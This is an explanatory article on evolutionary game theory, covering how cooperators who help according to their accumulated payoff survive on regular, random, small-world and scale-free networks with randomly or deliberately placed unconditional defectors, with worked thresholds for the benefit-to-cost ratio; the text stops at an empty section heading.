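# How conditional cooperators on networks withstand players who always defect

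## The game, the strategies and what "invasion" means

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours such as helping and cheating spread, persist or die out among players who affect one another's success. One branch places the players on a network, where each interacts with only a few neighbours. Some players decide whether to help based on how others have treated them, and a recurring question in this branch is what happens to their cooperation when some of their neighbours never help.

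Suppose a hundred people each have about eight acquaintances. Every day, each person asks a randomly chosen acquaintance for a favour that takes the helper one hour and saves the other person three. Ninety of them help readily after being treated well and become reluctant after being treated badly. The other ten accept every favour and never do one. They use up the time of the people around them, who then become less willing to help their own acquaintances, including those who have always helped. This reluctance may stay close to the ten, or it may spread until nobody helps anybody. Utkovski, Stojkoski and colleagues (2017) simulated almost exactly this arrangement in *Promoting cooperation by preventing exploitation*, with 100 nodes and an average of eight neighbours each.

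The ten players who always defect are called unconditional defectors, or AllD. The other ninety follow a conditional strategy, a rule that makes cooperation depend on past payoffs or past moves. Three such rules matter most here. Tit-for-tat repeats the partner's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move that brought a high payoff and switches after one that did not. Under the accumulated-payoff rule, a player's probability of helping rises with their total payoff so far.

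### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns the reward R; if both defect, each earns the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the "sucker's payoff" S. The dilemma requires T > R > P > S. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of around 1980, which Szabó and Fáth recount in detail in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Because T exceeds R and P exceeds S, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both players defect for this reason, each earns P when they could have earned R by cooperating.

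The donation game is a simpler special case. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A defector incurs no cost and gives no benefit.

| Row player's payoff | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = b − c | S = −c |
| **Player defects** | T = b | P = 0 |

Chowdhury (2026) points out in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* that a defector saves exactly c whatever the neighbours do. Universal defection is therefore the only state in which nobody gains by switching alone. The ratio b/c, which is 3 in the scene above, measures how large the benefit of cooperation is relative to its cost.

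Many lattice simulations define the payoffs differently. *Social diversity and promotion of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2007), for instance, sets T = b, R = 1 and P = S = 0. Here b is the temptation to defect, so a larger b makes cooperation harder, whereas in the donation game a larger b makes it easier. Thresholds cannot be converted from one form to the other, because in the donation game a cooperator who meets a defector earns c less than a defector would, while in the lattice form both earn 0.

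Models on networks also differ in how often people play. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, every player meets all k neighbours in every round, so a cooperator loses kc and gains b from each neighbour who cooperates. In the model of Utkovski and colleagues, each player asks one random neighbour to cooperate in each round. A player can therefore benefit at most once per round but may receive several requests, and players in some positions receive many more than others.

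### Four kinds of network

A network, or graph, consists of nodes (here, players) and the links between them. The degree of a node, written d or k, is its number of neighbours. In a regular graph, every node has the same degree. The regular graph used in most simulations is the square lattice, a grid on which each player has four neighbours, or eight if diagonals count. In a random regular graph, all nodes still have the same degree, but the links between them are random.

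An Erdős–Rényi random graph links each pair of nodes independently with the same probability, so degrees scatter moderately around their average. A Watts–Strogatz small-world graph starts as a ring in which every node is linked to its nearest neighbours. Each link then has some probability of having one end moved to a random node. According to Szabó and Fáth, moving little more than one link in a hundred is enough to make the distance between two typical nodes short, while a node's neighbours mostly remain linked to one another. A Barabási–Albert scale-free graph grows one node at a time, and each new node links to existing nodes with a probability proportional to their degree. Early nodes become hubs with very many neighbours, while most later ones keep only a few.

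Studies usually compare these graphs at equal average degree, so that any difference in cooperation comes from the arrangement of the links and not their number.

### Planted and spreading defectors

Much of the disagreement in this literature starts with what defectors can do. *Cooperation dynamics of generalized reciprocity in state-based social dilemmas* (Stojkoski, Utkovski and colleagues, 2018) models defectors as a fixed set of nodes that never cooperate, so they neither multiply nor disappear. The other players can change how much they help but not which rule they follow, so strategies don't compete. These defectors can do harm only by taking benefits and returning none.

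Spreading defectors can also win converts. Most models of this kind use imitation, in which a player copies the strategy of a neighbour, more often when that neighbour earned more. Szabó and Fáth give a common version. A player with payoff U₁ looks at one random neighbour with payoff U₂ and adopts that neighbour's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(U₁ − U₂)/K]),

where K stands for noise. At equal payoffs the chance is one half. If the neighbour earned one unit more, the chance is about 73 per cent at K = 1 and almost 100 per cent at K = 0.1. A defector beside a generous cooperator earns well, so under imitation generosity can finance its own replacement.

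The two designs can also be combined in one population. *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (2013) treats players who never change strategy among others who imitate. If all the zealots hold the same strategy, it eventually takes over any finite population, so the remaining question is how long that takes. *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* (2012) treats an intermediate case, in which a zealot due to update switches to cooperation with probability p and otherwise copies like any other player. The same rule could be used for players who favour defection.

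"Invasion" means different things in different papers. For Chowdhury, it means that the descendants of a single mutant replace the whole population, which biologists call fixation. Others mean only that a rare type initially increases in number. Utkovski and colleagues write of an "invasion of defectors" when they turn a random share of the nodes into permanent defectors, although defection never spreads to other nodes in their model. A strategy might withstand this last kind of invasion indefinitely and still lose to a single defector whom others can copy.

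### One answer for everyone, or one for each neighbour

Most network models have a player take the same action towards all neighbours. *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* contrasts this convention with the human habit of choosing whom to help. In *Diverse strategic identities induce dynamical states in evolutionary games* (2020), a player instead holds a separate strategy for every link and can cooperate with some neighbours while defecting against others.

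Suppose a player has four neighbours, one of whom always defects, and let b = 3 and c = 1. If the player can defect against that neighbour alone, it gets 3 × (3 − 1) = 6 per round by cooperating with the other three. If it must choose one action for all four, cooperating gives it 9 − 4 = 5 per round. Defecting gives it 9 for one round, but also punishes the three neighbours who cooperated, and they may stop cooperating if they are conditional cooperators themselves.

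However, a player who responds to each partner separately must recognise each one and remember what it did. Stojkoski and colleagues argue that this makes such reciprocity doubtful wherever partners are anonymous or players have simple minds. A player using the accumulated-payoff rule needs to know only its own state and payoff.

### Three meanings of survival

The claim that cooperation survives can mean any of three things. The weakest is that some cooperation remains somewhere, at any level. Stojkoski and colleagues locate the point below which everyone's probability of helping falls to zero, and anything above that point counts as survival in this sense. Researchers who simulate imitation on lattices normally use the same standard when they report the share of cooperators still present.

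In their trials with planted defectors, Utkovski and colleagues count a network as a failure if it has no "strong" node, even if many of its players sometimes help. A strong node is one that ends up cooperating with probability 1 while still earning a positive payoff. The strictest standard is that everyone except the defectors cooperates fully, and the second threshold that Stojkoski and colleagues calculate is for this standard.

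Suppose that in the example of a hundred people, the ninety settle into granting half of all requests. Cooperation then survives by the mildest standard but not by the other two. The network also meets the middle standard if one of the ninety, in a sheltered part of the network, comes to grant every request at a profit. It meets the strictest standard only if all ninety always help. Each standard requires a b/c at least as high as the one before, and the graph that does best by one standard need not do best by another.

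### Network reciprocity, the baseline

Conditional rules are interesting only if they achieve more than plain cooperators, who use no memory. In a well-mixed population, where everyone meets everyone, defectors earn more than plain cooperators and drive them to extinction. On a network, plain cooperators sometimes survive because they cluster together and mostly help one another, an effect called network reciprocity.

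Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that cooperators can survive among defectors on a square lattice. Each player plays against its eight neighbours with payoffs T = b, R = 1 and P = S = 0. All players then simultaneously adopt the strategy of the highest earner in their neighbourhood, themselves included. On a straight front between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors, each cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while a cooperator further back earns 8. Each defector on the front has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b. The defectors on the front therefore become cooperators when 3b < 5, or b < 5/3, and the cooperators there become defectors when 3b > 8, or b > 8/3. Between these two values of b, the front does not move.

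A defector at the corner of a block of defectors touches five cooperators and earns 5b, which exceeds the best-placed cooperator's payoff of 8 when b is above 8/5. When b is between 8/5 and 5/3, cooperators advance along straight edges while defectors spread from corners, and Szabó and Fáth report that the resulting mixture hardly depends on the starting arrangement. Outside this range the starting arrangement matters a great deal, because cooperators survive only if they happen to begin in compact groups.

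The protection is rather fragile. When players update one at a time and with some noise, the fronts become ragged, which helps defectors. On a lattice with four neighbours and K = 0.4, Szabó and Fáth report that cooperators die out at b ≈ 1.073, a temptation only 7 per cent above the reward for mutual cooperation. They also report in their review that removing up to about 5 per cent of the sites from a lattice raised the share of cooperators, because the empty sites acted like sterile defectors, which cannot spread, and blocked the path of defectors that could.

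*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) derives the condition under which selection favours cooperators in the donation game, b/c > k, where b/c is the benefit-to-cost ratio and k is the number of neighbours. In the model, a random player dies and the neighbours compete for the empty site in proportion to their fitness. When a cooperator and a defector compete, the cooperator has, on average, exactly one more cooperating neighbour, which adds b to its payoff. Helping its own k neighbours reduces its payoff by ck. The difference is b − ck, which is positive when b/c > k. With four neighbours, a favour's benefit must be more than four times its cost, and fewer neighbours make cooperation easier.

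Whether selection favours cooperation depends on the order of events as well as on b/c. If a player instead compares its own strategy with its neighbours' and imitates in proportion to fitness, the threshold rises to k + 2. If players first compete to reproduce and the offspring then replaces a random neighbour, cooperators are never favoured in the graphs that Ohtsuki and colleagues analysed. That result assumes links of equal strength. Chowdhury has since shown that, on any network of at least six nodes with a path that visits them all, some choice of unequal link strengths lets selection favour cooperation under this rule at any b/c above 1.

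Selection "favours" cooperation here if one cooperator, placed at random among N − 1 defectors, takes over the population with a probability above 1/N, the chance it would have if payoffs made no difference. In a population of 100, a 1.1 per cent chance is enough. The derivation of b/c > k assumes weak selection, meaning that the game changes fitness only slightly, and a population much larger than k. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule with a million simulated runs per setting, in populations of 100 and 500. In those runs, b/c > k appeared necessary but not quite sufficient, and the fit was poorest on irregular graphs with many links.

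They also suggested testing the idea on people, and expected more cooperation where players have fewer links. Experiments on lattices have been discouraging. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the behaviour of 400 people, some on a fixed square lattice and some in a population that was reshuffled after each interaction. Earlier experiments had found much less cooperation than the models predict.

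Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, extended the degree rule to networks whose links differ in strength, provided the strengths add up to the same total at every node. An "effective degree" then replaces k. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, review the field and describe methods that now give exact conditions for any network. These methods still assume weak selection and simple games, and the computation they need grows quickly with population size. A population of about a thousand exceeds the memory of a personal laptop, though the same laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000 players. For strong selection, simulation remains the main tool.

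The more basic reason this theory does not cover planted defectors is that it measures success by the probability that cooperators take over the whole population. If even one player can never be converted, that probability is zero at every b/c. Anyone studying cooperation alongside permanent defectors has to use one of the three meanings of survival instead.

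## Helping according to accumulated payoff, with defectors placed at random

The accumulated-payoff rule that Utkovski and colleagues studied requires a player only to notice its own losses, not to recognise or remember defectors. The idea comes from animal behaviour. Rutte and Taborsky (2007), in *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, trained female rats to pull a stick that produced food for a partner. The rats pulled more often for an unknown partner if they had received help beforehand. Biologists call this habit generalized reciprocity, which means helping anyone if someone has helped you.

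One proposed mechanism is that receiving help changes an animal's internal state, which shapes its next decision. Barta, McNamara and colleagues had already found in *Cooperation among non-relatives evolves by state-dependent generalized reciprocity* that this kind of cooperation can evolve even in large groups. Utkovski and colleagues assumed this behavior and asked how much cooperation it supports on a network.

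Van Doorn and Taborsky (2011) write in *The Evolution of Generalized Reciprocity on Social Interaction Networks* that the anonymity of generalized reciprocity leaves it defenceless against defectors, because a player who ignores identities cannot single out the one who refused to help. Utkovski and colleagues nevertheless found that the accumulated-payoff rule protects every player who uses it from lasting exploitation. Both claims are correct, and the mathematics of the rule shows why they are compatible.

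### The rule, round by round

In each round, every player asks one random neighbour for help. A player who receives requests makes one random decision for the whole round and grants either all of them or none. Each granted request costs the helper c and gives the asker b. The player then adds the round's gains and losses to its running total Y, and the new total sets its probability p of helping in the next round:

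p = 1 / (1 + exp[−κ(Y − ω)])

This is the logistic function, which has an S-shaped curve. The midpoint ω is the total at which a player helps half the time, and κ sets how steeply the curve rises there. With κ = 1 and ω = 0, a player helps 12 per cent of the time at a total of −2 and 88 per cent of the time at a total of +2.

Averaging over the random choices gives player i's expected payoff per round:

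yᵢ = b × (average p of i's neighbours) − c × zᵢ × pᵢ

The first term is what i can expect from its own single request. The second is the cost of granting other players' requests, and zᵢ is the average number of requests that i receives per round. A neighbour with d neighbours of its own picks i on average once in d rounds, so zᵢ is the sum of 1/d over all of i's neighbours. Utkovski and colleagues call zᵢ the neighbourhood importance index.

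Suppose A, B and C all know one another, and D knows only C.

| Player | Neighbours | Requests received per round (z) |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | B, C | 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83 |
| **B** | A, C | 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83 |
| **C** | A, B, D | 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2 |
| **D** | C | 1/3 = 0.33 |

C sends one request per round but receives two. D's only neighbor is C, so D asks C every round, while C asks D only once in three rounds. Since each player sends exactly one request per round, the average z on any network is 1, and a player can have a z below 1 only if another player has a z above 1. On a regular graph, every player's z is 1.

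The same index appears in models of reproduction on networks. Brewster, Lippner and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation location in structured populations*, call it a node's temperature, because it measures how often neighbours' offspring replace the individual there. On a star, where one hub is linked to all the other N − 1 nodes and those nodes have no other links, the hub's value is N − 1 and each outer node's is 1/(N − 1). Brewster and colleagues found that when a new type takes over a population, the old type tends to survive longest at nodes with a low value. Such nodes also shelter cooperation under the accumulated-payoff rule, but for a different reason.

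### Where the probabilities settle

The formula for yᵢ replaces chance events with their averages, so it could be inaccurate. Utkovski and colleagues therefore compared it with the random version on graphs of 100 nodes, at b/c = 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, with every player starting at a 5 per cent chance of helping. The two versions gave almost the same long-run results. The long-run probabilities depend only on b/c, but the separate sizes of b and c affect how quickly players reach them.

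In a steady state, every player's p is constant. Since p depends only on the running total, the total must be constant (a payoff of zero per round), growing without limit (p = 1) or falling without limit (p = 0). The total cannot keep falling, because a player who never helps has no costs. If even one neighbour sometimes helps, that player's total rises and it begins helping again. A player can therefore stay at p = 0 only if all its neighbours do, and all their neighbours, and so on through the whole network. Unless all help has ceased, every player ends up either breaking even or always helping at a profit.

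In the long run, no player has a negative payoff per round, but a player's lifetime total can still be negative. With the midpoint at zero, a player who starts with a total of zero and settles below a 50 per cent chance of helping has a negative total and never recovers the loss. Neither κ nor ω appears in the steady-state conditions, so the exact shape of the curve does not affect where the probabilities settle.

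Whether help ceases altogether depends on the sum of all payoffs. Each granted request adds b − c to this sum, so the sum per round is (b − c) times the expected number of granted requests. If b is smaller than c, any help makes the sum negative, so at least one player must be losing, which cannot happen in a steady state. Cooperation therefore needs a b/c of at least 1. If b is larger than c, any help makes the sum positive, so at least one player must be earning a profit and therefore always helps, which makes that player a strong node.

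Utkovski and colleagues conclude from this sum that help never dies out when b/c is above 1. The steady-state sum alone does not quite prove this, because it is also zero when nobody helps. Tracking the sum over time completes the proof, because the players' combined running total grows every round as long as anyone helps. The individual totals therefore cannot all fall without limit, as they would have to for everyone's help to vanish.

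On networks with several kinds of relationship, the b/c limit of 1 applies to the network as a whole, not to each kind. Stojkoski, Utkovski and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Multiplex Network Structure in Cooperation through Generalized Reciprocity*, gave each kind its own layer of links and let every player be active in one layer per round. Help could survive in a layer where b/c was below 1, provided another layer had a b/c above 1. Players kept one running total of payoffs for both layers, so they earned enough in the profitable layer to stay willing to help in the other.

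Everyone can help all the time only if b/c is at least as large as the largest z in the network. If all players always help, player i earns b − c × zᵢ, which is negative when zᵢ exceeds b/c. The condition is also sufficient when b/c is above 1. Suppose it holds but some players stay below p = 1. The player with the lowest p breaks even, so the average p of its neighbours equals its own p multiplied by z and divided by b/c. Since z is at most b/c, that average is no higher than the lowest p in the network. It cannot be lower either, so all the neighbours must share the lowest p and z must equal b/c. Repeating the argument from neighbour to neighbour shows that z equals b/c at every node. Because the average z is 1, b/c would have to be 1, which contradicts the assumption that it is above 1.

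In the four-player example, everyone always helps when b/c is at least 2. At b/c = 1.5, C would lose half a unit of cost per round by always helping, so its accumulated payoff falls until it grants only 75 per cent of requests and breaks even. The other three always help, and A and B each gain 0.48 units of cost per round while D gains 0.79. When b/c drops below about 1.08, A and B also begin to refuse some requests, even though their z is only 0.83, because C seldom helps them. A z of at most b/c is therefore necessary for a player to always help, but not sufficient. D always helps at any b/c above 1.

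Utkovski and colleagues compared the four kinds of network on graphs with 1,000 nodes and an average degree of 8. On the regular graph, everyone helped fully as soon as b exceeded c. Of the other three, the small-world graph needed the lowest b/c for full cooperation, followed by the random graph. The scale-free graph needed the highest because its hubs receive so many requests. At low b/c, however, the scale-free graph had the largest share of strong nodes of the three.

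On a regular graph with eight neighbours per player, the degree rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues requires a b/c above 8, while the accumulated-payoff rule requires only slightly more than 1. The thresholds differ because plain cooperators under the degree rule have to outcompete a rival strategy, while players under the accumulated-payoff rule only have to cover their own costs. Utkovski and colleagues warn against comparing such rules directly.

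### What a defecting neighbour costs

Utkovski and colleagues next turned some nodes into planted defectors, which still send requests of their own. A conditional player, meaning anyone who follows the accumulated-payoff rule, therefore receives as many requests as before but gets help from fewer neighbours. If only qᵢ of its dᵢ neighbours are conditional players, its own request reaches one of them with probability qᵢ/dᵢ, and its income per round is at most b × qᵢ/dᵢ. Always helping still costs c × zᵢ. It can therefore help all the time only if

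b/c ≥ (dᵢ/qᵢ) × zᵢ

Defecting neighbours have the same effect as a higher z. For all conditional players to cooperate fully, b/c must be at least as large as the right-hand side for each of them.

On a regular graph of degree 8, z is 1 and the threshold is 8/q. The last two columns of the table show the share of players in each position if each neighbour independently defects with a probability of 10 or 30 per cent.

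| Defecting neighbours | Conditional neighbours (q) | Lowest b/c for always helping | Share of players, 10% defectors | Share of players, 30% defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 43% | 6% |
| 1 | 7 | 1.14 | 38% | 20% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.33 | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 5 | 1.6 | 3.3% | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5% | 14% |
| 5 | 3 | 2.67 | 0.04% | 4.7% |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | under 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | under 0.01% | 0.1% |
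| 8 | 0 | no b/c is enough | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The b/c needed for full cooperation rises slowly at first and then steeply as the number of defectors grows. With 10 defectors among 100 players, about three of the 90 conditional players have three defecting neighbours, so full cooperation typically needs a b/c of at least 1.6. With 30 defectors, about three of the 70 conditional players have five defecting neighbours, and full cooperation typically needs at least 2.67. The players with the most defecting neighbours determine the ratio needed for the whole network, even if most of the others could help at a much lower one.

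The thresholds in the table assume that all conditional neighbours always help, but often they don't, because they have defecting neighbours of their own. Suppose 100 players form a ring, each with two neighbours, so that z is 1 for everyone, and one of them defects. The two players beside the defector can always help only if b/c is at least 2. At b/c = 1.5, each of these two grants 75 per cent of requests, and everyone else always helps at a profit. At b/c = 1.1, the second and third players on each side also get less help because of the defector, although they never deal with it. The first player on each side grants 42 per cent of requests, the second 77 per cent and the third 97 per cent, while the rest always help.

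Van Doorn and Taborsky's objection is compatible with the protection that Utkovski and colleagues found. A player who ignores identities can defend itself only by helping everyone less, including helpful neighbours, but its loss per round to the defector then shrinks towards zero. For example, in the averaged model, a player whose neighbours all defect, with z = 1, c = 1, κ = 1, ω = 0 and a starting total of zero, loses about 7 units in its first 1,000 rounds and only about 7 more over the rest of the first million. An unconditional cooperator in the same position would lose 1,000 units in the first 1,000 rounds.

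Stojkoski and colleagues proved, in their study of state-based social dilemmas, that the stable steady state is unique. It has the highest total probability of helping of any arrangement in which no conditional player loses. As long as somebody helps at the start, two networks with the same links, defectors and b/c therefore end up with the same level of help, even if one has a history of mistrust and the other a history of generosity.

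### Why scale-free graphs held out longest

Utkovski and colleagues tested robustness by varying b/c and the share of randomly placed defectors. For each combination, they counted how many of 100 graphs, each with 100 nodes and an average degree of 8, had no strong nodes left. Scale-free graphs lost all their strong nodes least often, and random graphs slightly more often. Small-world and regular graphs did so most often, with similar results.

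This reverses the order found without defectors, when the regular graph did best and the scale-free graph worst. The reversal comes partly from the defectors and partly from measuring the survival of one strong node instead of full cooperation. Full cooperation depends on the player with the largest z, and the hubs of a scale-free graph have a very large z. The survival of one strong node depends on the players with the smallest z. A scale-free graph also has many of these, because most of its nodes have few neighbours, and some of those neighbours are hubs, which spread their requests over many others.

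For example, a node in a scale-free graph whose four neighbours have degrees 40, 30, 20 and 10 has a z of 1/40 + 1/30 + 1/20 + 1/10, or about 0.21. If two of the four defect, its threshold doubles to 0.42, which is below 1, so it satisfies the condition at any b/c that allows cooperation at all. On a regular graph, a node with half its neighbours defecting has a threshold of 2. The small-world graph does little better because its links are spread almost as evenly, so few of its nodes have a z far below 1.

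A small z does not guarantee that a node stays strong, because its neighbours may be hubs, which often refuse to help. A hub with z = 5 can grant at most 30 per cent of requests at b/c = 1.5 without a net loss. If the two remaining neighbours in the example both help at that rate, the node earns 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.225 per round and spends 0.21, in units of the cost of helping, for a net gain of only 0.015. Utkovski and colleagues' explanation in terms of z therefore identifies the nodes with the best chance of staying strong, but whether they do also depends on how much their neighbours help.

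### One strong node as a measure of robustness

A network with one strong node among 100 and a network where everyone helps pass this test in the same way. The star, an extreme case of a network with a hub, shows how little cooperation the test can require.

Suppose 100 outer players each have a link only to the hub, and 50 of them defect. At b/c = 1.5, the hub receives 100 requests per round and earns enough to grant only 0.75 per cent of them. Each of the 50 outer players who follow the rule receives a request once in 100 rounds, always grants it, and gains slightly more from the hub than it loses by granting requests. All 50 are strong nodes, so the star counts as robust. Yet players grant on average about 1.25 of the 101 requests made per round.

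If all 101 players are linked to one another and 50 of them again defect, each conditional player has 50 conditional neighbours out of 100, so the threshold is exactly 2. At b/c = 1.5, all help ceases and the network fails the test. At b/c = 2.1, all 51 conditional players always help and the players grant about half of all requests, while on the star they still grant fewer than 2 per cent. The star passes the test at a lower b/c, but the fully linked network produces over thirty times as much help once it passes.

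The test is a sound measure only of whether any help survives. Suppose there were no strong node and every conditional player exactly broke even. Payoffs are proportional to the probabilities of helping, so if everyone halved their help, everyone would still break even, and nothing would fix the level of help. Such a balance is possible only at isolated values of b/c. At any other value, conditional players can all break even only if none of them helps. A whole population that settled into granting half of all requests would therefore be a coincidence. Stojkoski and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. Apart from them, a network without a strong node has no cooperation, so the mildest and middle standards of survival are equivalent under this rule.

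Whether help survives also depends on the size of the network. On a ring at b/c = 1.1, a stretch of seven conditional players between two defectors keeps a strong node in the middle, but in a stretch of six all help dies out. If half the players, chosen at random, always defect, a ring of 100 players has on average only 0.4 stretches of seven or more, and help dies out on many such rings. A ring of 10,000 players has about 39 such stretches, so help almost always survives somewhere on it, even though the share of defectors and b/c are the same. The thresholds that Utkovski and colleagues found for 100 nodes therefore may not hold for larger networks.

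The ranking also depends on defectors being placed at random. On the star, cooperation ends at once if the hub is a defector, but a few randomly chosen nodes usually don't include the hub. Stojkoski and colleagues, who placed defectors deliberately, found that scale-free graphs lost all cooperation more easily than random or regular graphs.

Defectors do very well in these simulations. In the fully linked network at b = 2.1 and c = 1, a defector earns 1.07 per round and a conditional player earns 0.05. Their success would matter if other players could copy them. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) found that generalized reciprocity often leads to widespread defection when players imitate one another.

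### Players who forget

The protection against lasting losses depends on players remembering their past payoffs perfectly, though they need not remember one another. Utkovski and colleagues also considered players who gradually forget these payoffs. Before adding each round's payoff, such a player multiplies its old total by a weight r between 0 and 1. With r = 1, the player forgets nothing. With r = 0.9, a loss counts for 90 per cent of its original size after one round and about 35 per cent after ten.

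The running total then settles at y/(1 − r), where the amount a player forgets each round equals the amount it gains or loses, instead of growing or falling without limit. Because the total stays finite, p stays strictly between 0 and 1, so no player is certain to help any more. There are then no strong nodes in the exact sense, and the test of robustness would need a new definition.

Forgetting also allows players to keep losing indefinitely. With the midpoint at zero, a player with an empty record helps half the time, and one who helps less often must have a negative total. Under perfect memory, the total can stay negative because of past losses, even after the player stops losing. A forgetful player's old losses fade, so the total can stay negative only if new losses keep replacing them.

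The player whose neighbours all defect, with z = 1 and c = 1, settles at a 3.4 per cent chance of helping when r = 0.99 and a 16 per cent chance when r = 0.9. At r = 0.9, it loses about 160 units in every 1,000 rounds for as long as the game lasts. As the player forgets, its willingness to help keeps recovering, and the defectors gain from this.

Above some value of b/c, the protection returns. Utkovski and colleagues could not calculate this value in general, because it depends on the network and on r, but without defectors it lies between 1 and the largest z. The upper limit comes from considering the player who helps least, who also has the lowest payoff because all players use the same curve. Its neighbours help at least as often as it does, so its payoff is at least p × (b − c × z), which is not negative if b/c is at least z. In that case no player loses, because all the others have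 payoffs at least as high. On a regular graph the two limits are equal, and any b/c above 1 protects everyone however much they forget.

The same argument works with planted defectors if (d/q) × z replaces z. A forgetful population is then certainly safe if b/c reaches the level at which players with perfect memory would all cooperate fully. On the regular graph with 10 per cent defectors, that level is typically 1.6 or more. A player whose neighbours all defect always loses, whatever b/c is.

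Players who forget all earlier rounds are not necessarily fully exploited, because much depends on what a player does with an empty record. If r = 0, only the last round counts, and if the curve is steep enough, a player always helps after a positive payoff and never helps otherwise. A player with a payoff of zero then refuses, whereas under the smoother curve it would help half the time. When two players ask each other for help every round and b is larger than c, the rule works as follows.

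| Own last move | Partner's last move | Payoff | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | Helped | b − c, positive | Help |
| Refused | Helped | b, positive | Help |
| Helped | Refused | −c, negative | Refuse |
| Refused | Refused | 0 | Refuse |

In every row, the player copies the partner's last move, as in tit-for-tat. Against an unconditional defector, such a player loses c at most once and then never helps again. The rule differs from tit-for-tat only in the first move, which depends on the starting total instead of always being cooperation.

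With more than two players, the correspondence no longer holds, because one payoff combines the results of interactions with several neighbours. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and a player receives help once and grants three requests in the same round. Its payoff is 3 − 3 = 0, so in the next round it refuses everyone, including the neighbour who has just helped it.

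## When the same rule collapses, with defectors placed by design

Suppose 100 players, half of whom always defect, stand on a 10-by-10 square lattice that wraps around at its edges, so that everyone has four neighbours. If the defectors occupy alternate sites, like the black squares of a chessboard, every conditional player has four defecting neighbours, and help dies out however large b/c is. If the defectors instead fill five adjacent rows, the conditional players hold the other five, and some of their help survives whenever b/c is above 1.07.

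Utkovski and colleagues scattered their defectors at random, so their results average over many arrangements. Stojkoski and colleagues derived a condition that shows whether help dies out in any single arrangement. They then put defectors in chosen positions on three kinds of graph. The scale-free graph, which had held out longest against random defectors, collapsed most easily.

### Games in which the rule can collapse

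Stojkoski and colleagues also applied the accumulated-payoff rule to games other than the donation game. In their framework, a player's payoff is a benefit that grows with other players' cooperation, minus a cost that grows with its own. Such a game is a social dilemma if, beyond some level of cooperation, the cost of cooperating a little more exceeds the player's own gain but not the total gain to all players. The prisoner's dilemma fits this description. So do the public goods game, in which players pay into a common project that multiplies their contributions, and the harvesting of a shared resource that grows back slowly.

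The rule also applies to the snowdrift game, but there it never collapses. A snowdrift blocks the road for two drivers, and each can shovel or wait. A driver who shovels alone bears the whole cost c but still gains, because getting home is worth b, which is more than c. So a conditional player gains by shovelling even if all its neighbours defect, and every conditional player ends up cooperating fully, wherever the defectors are. Cooperation can die out only in games where a player loses by cooperating alone, such as the donation game.

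### When help pays for itself

The steady state has the most cooperation of any arrangement in which no conditional player loses. In the donation game, each player also helps at the highest rate it has in any such arrangement. If two such arrangements are combined so that every player helps at the higher of its two rates, nobody loses in the combined arrangement either, because each player receives at least as much as it did in the arrangement its rate came from. Turning a conditional player into a defector can therefore never increase anyone else's help. Help dies out when the only arrangement in which nobody loses is one in which nobody helps.

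Whether any other arrangement exists depends on what players do after receiving a favour. A conditional player who breaks even uses everything it gains to help others, so each favour it receives lets it give b/c new ones. Some of these go to defectors, who pass nothing on. Help continues if the new favours that reach conditional players are at least as many as the favours that made them possible.

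Stojkoski and colleagues give no example small enough to check by hand, so the thresholds below come from applying their condition to a square lattice. Suppose nine conditional players form a three-by-three block surrounded by defectors, and each player's four neighbours ask it for help equally often. A player in the middle of a side then gives a quarter of its favours to the centre, half to the two corners beside it and a quarter to a defector. The centre gives all its favours to side players, and each corner gives half to side players and half to defectors. After two steps, half of the favours that side players give therefore return to side players, a quarter through the centre and a quarter through the corners. Since favours multiply by b/c at each step, help sustains itself if (b/c)² × ½ is above 1, or b/c is above 1.41.

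For larger groups, it is easier to use a matrix, or table of numbers. The payoff matrix has a row and a column for each conditional player and none for the defectors. The entry in A's row and B's column is how much A's payoff rises when B starts helping. The entry in A's own row and column is minus A's cost of helping. Given how often each player helps, the matrix gives everyone's payoff. For certain patterns of helping, every player's payoff is the same multiple of its own rate of helping, and that multiple is called an eigenvalue.

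In the three-by-three block, such a pattern has the centre helping at twice the corners' rate and the side players at 1.41 times that rate. If the corners' rate is 1, the rates of the centre's four neighbours add up to 5.66, which is 2.83 times the centre's own rate of 2. For side players and corners, too, the neighbours' rates add up to 2.83 times the player's own. This multiple is the largest eigenvalue of the block's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. Each player sends its request to one of four neighbours, so its payoff is (2.83 × b/4 − c) times its own rate of helping. The expression in brackets is the largest eigenvalue of the payoff matrix, and it is positive if b/c is above 4/2.83, or 1.41.

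Stojkoski and colleagues show that help dies out if the largest eigenvalue of the payoff matrix is negative. One step of their proof requires a symmetric matrix, meaning that A's help is worth as much to B as B's is to A, but on irregular graphs the matrix usually isn't symmetric. For the donation game, using a weighted sum of payoffs removes this requirement. Each conditional player in a connected group can get a positive weight such that the weighted sum of payoffs always equals the largest eigenvalue times the weighted sum of the rates of helping. The weighted sum of payoffs replaces the plain sum used in the case without defectors, so help dies out if the eigenvalue is negative and survives if it is positive.

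### Blocks of conditional players on a lattice

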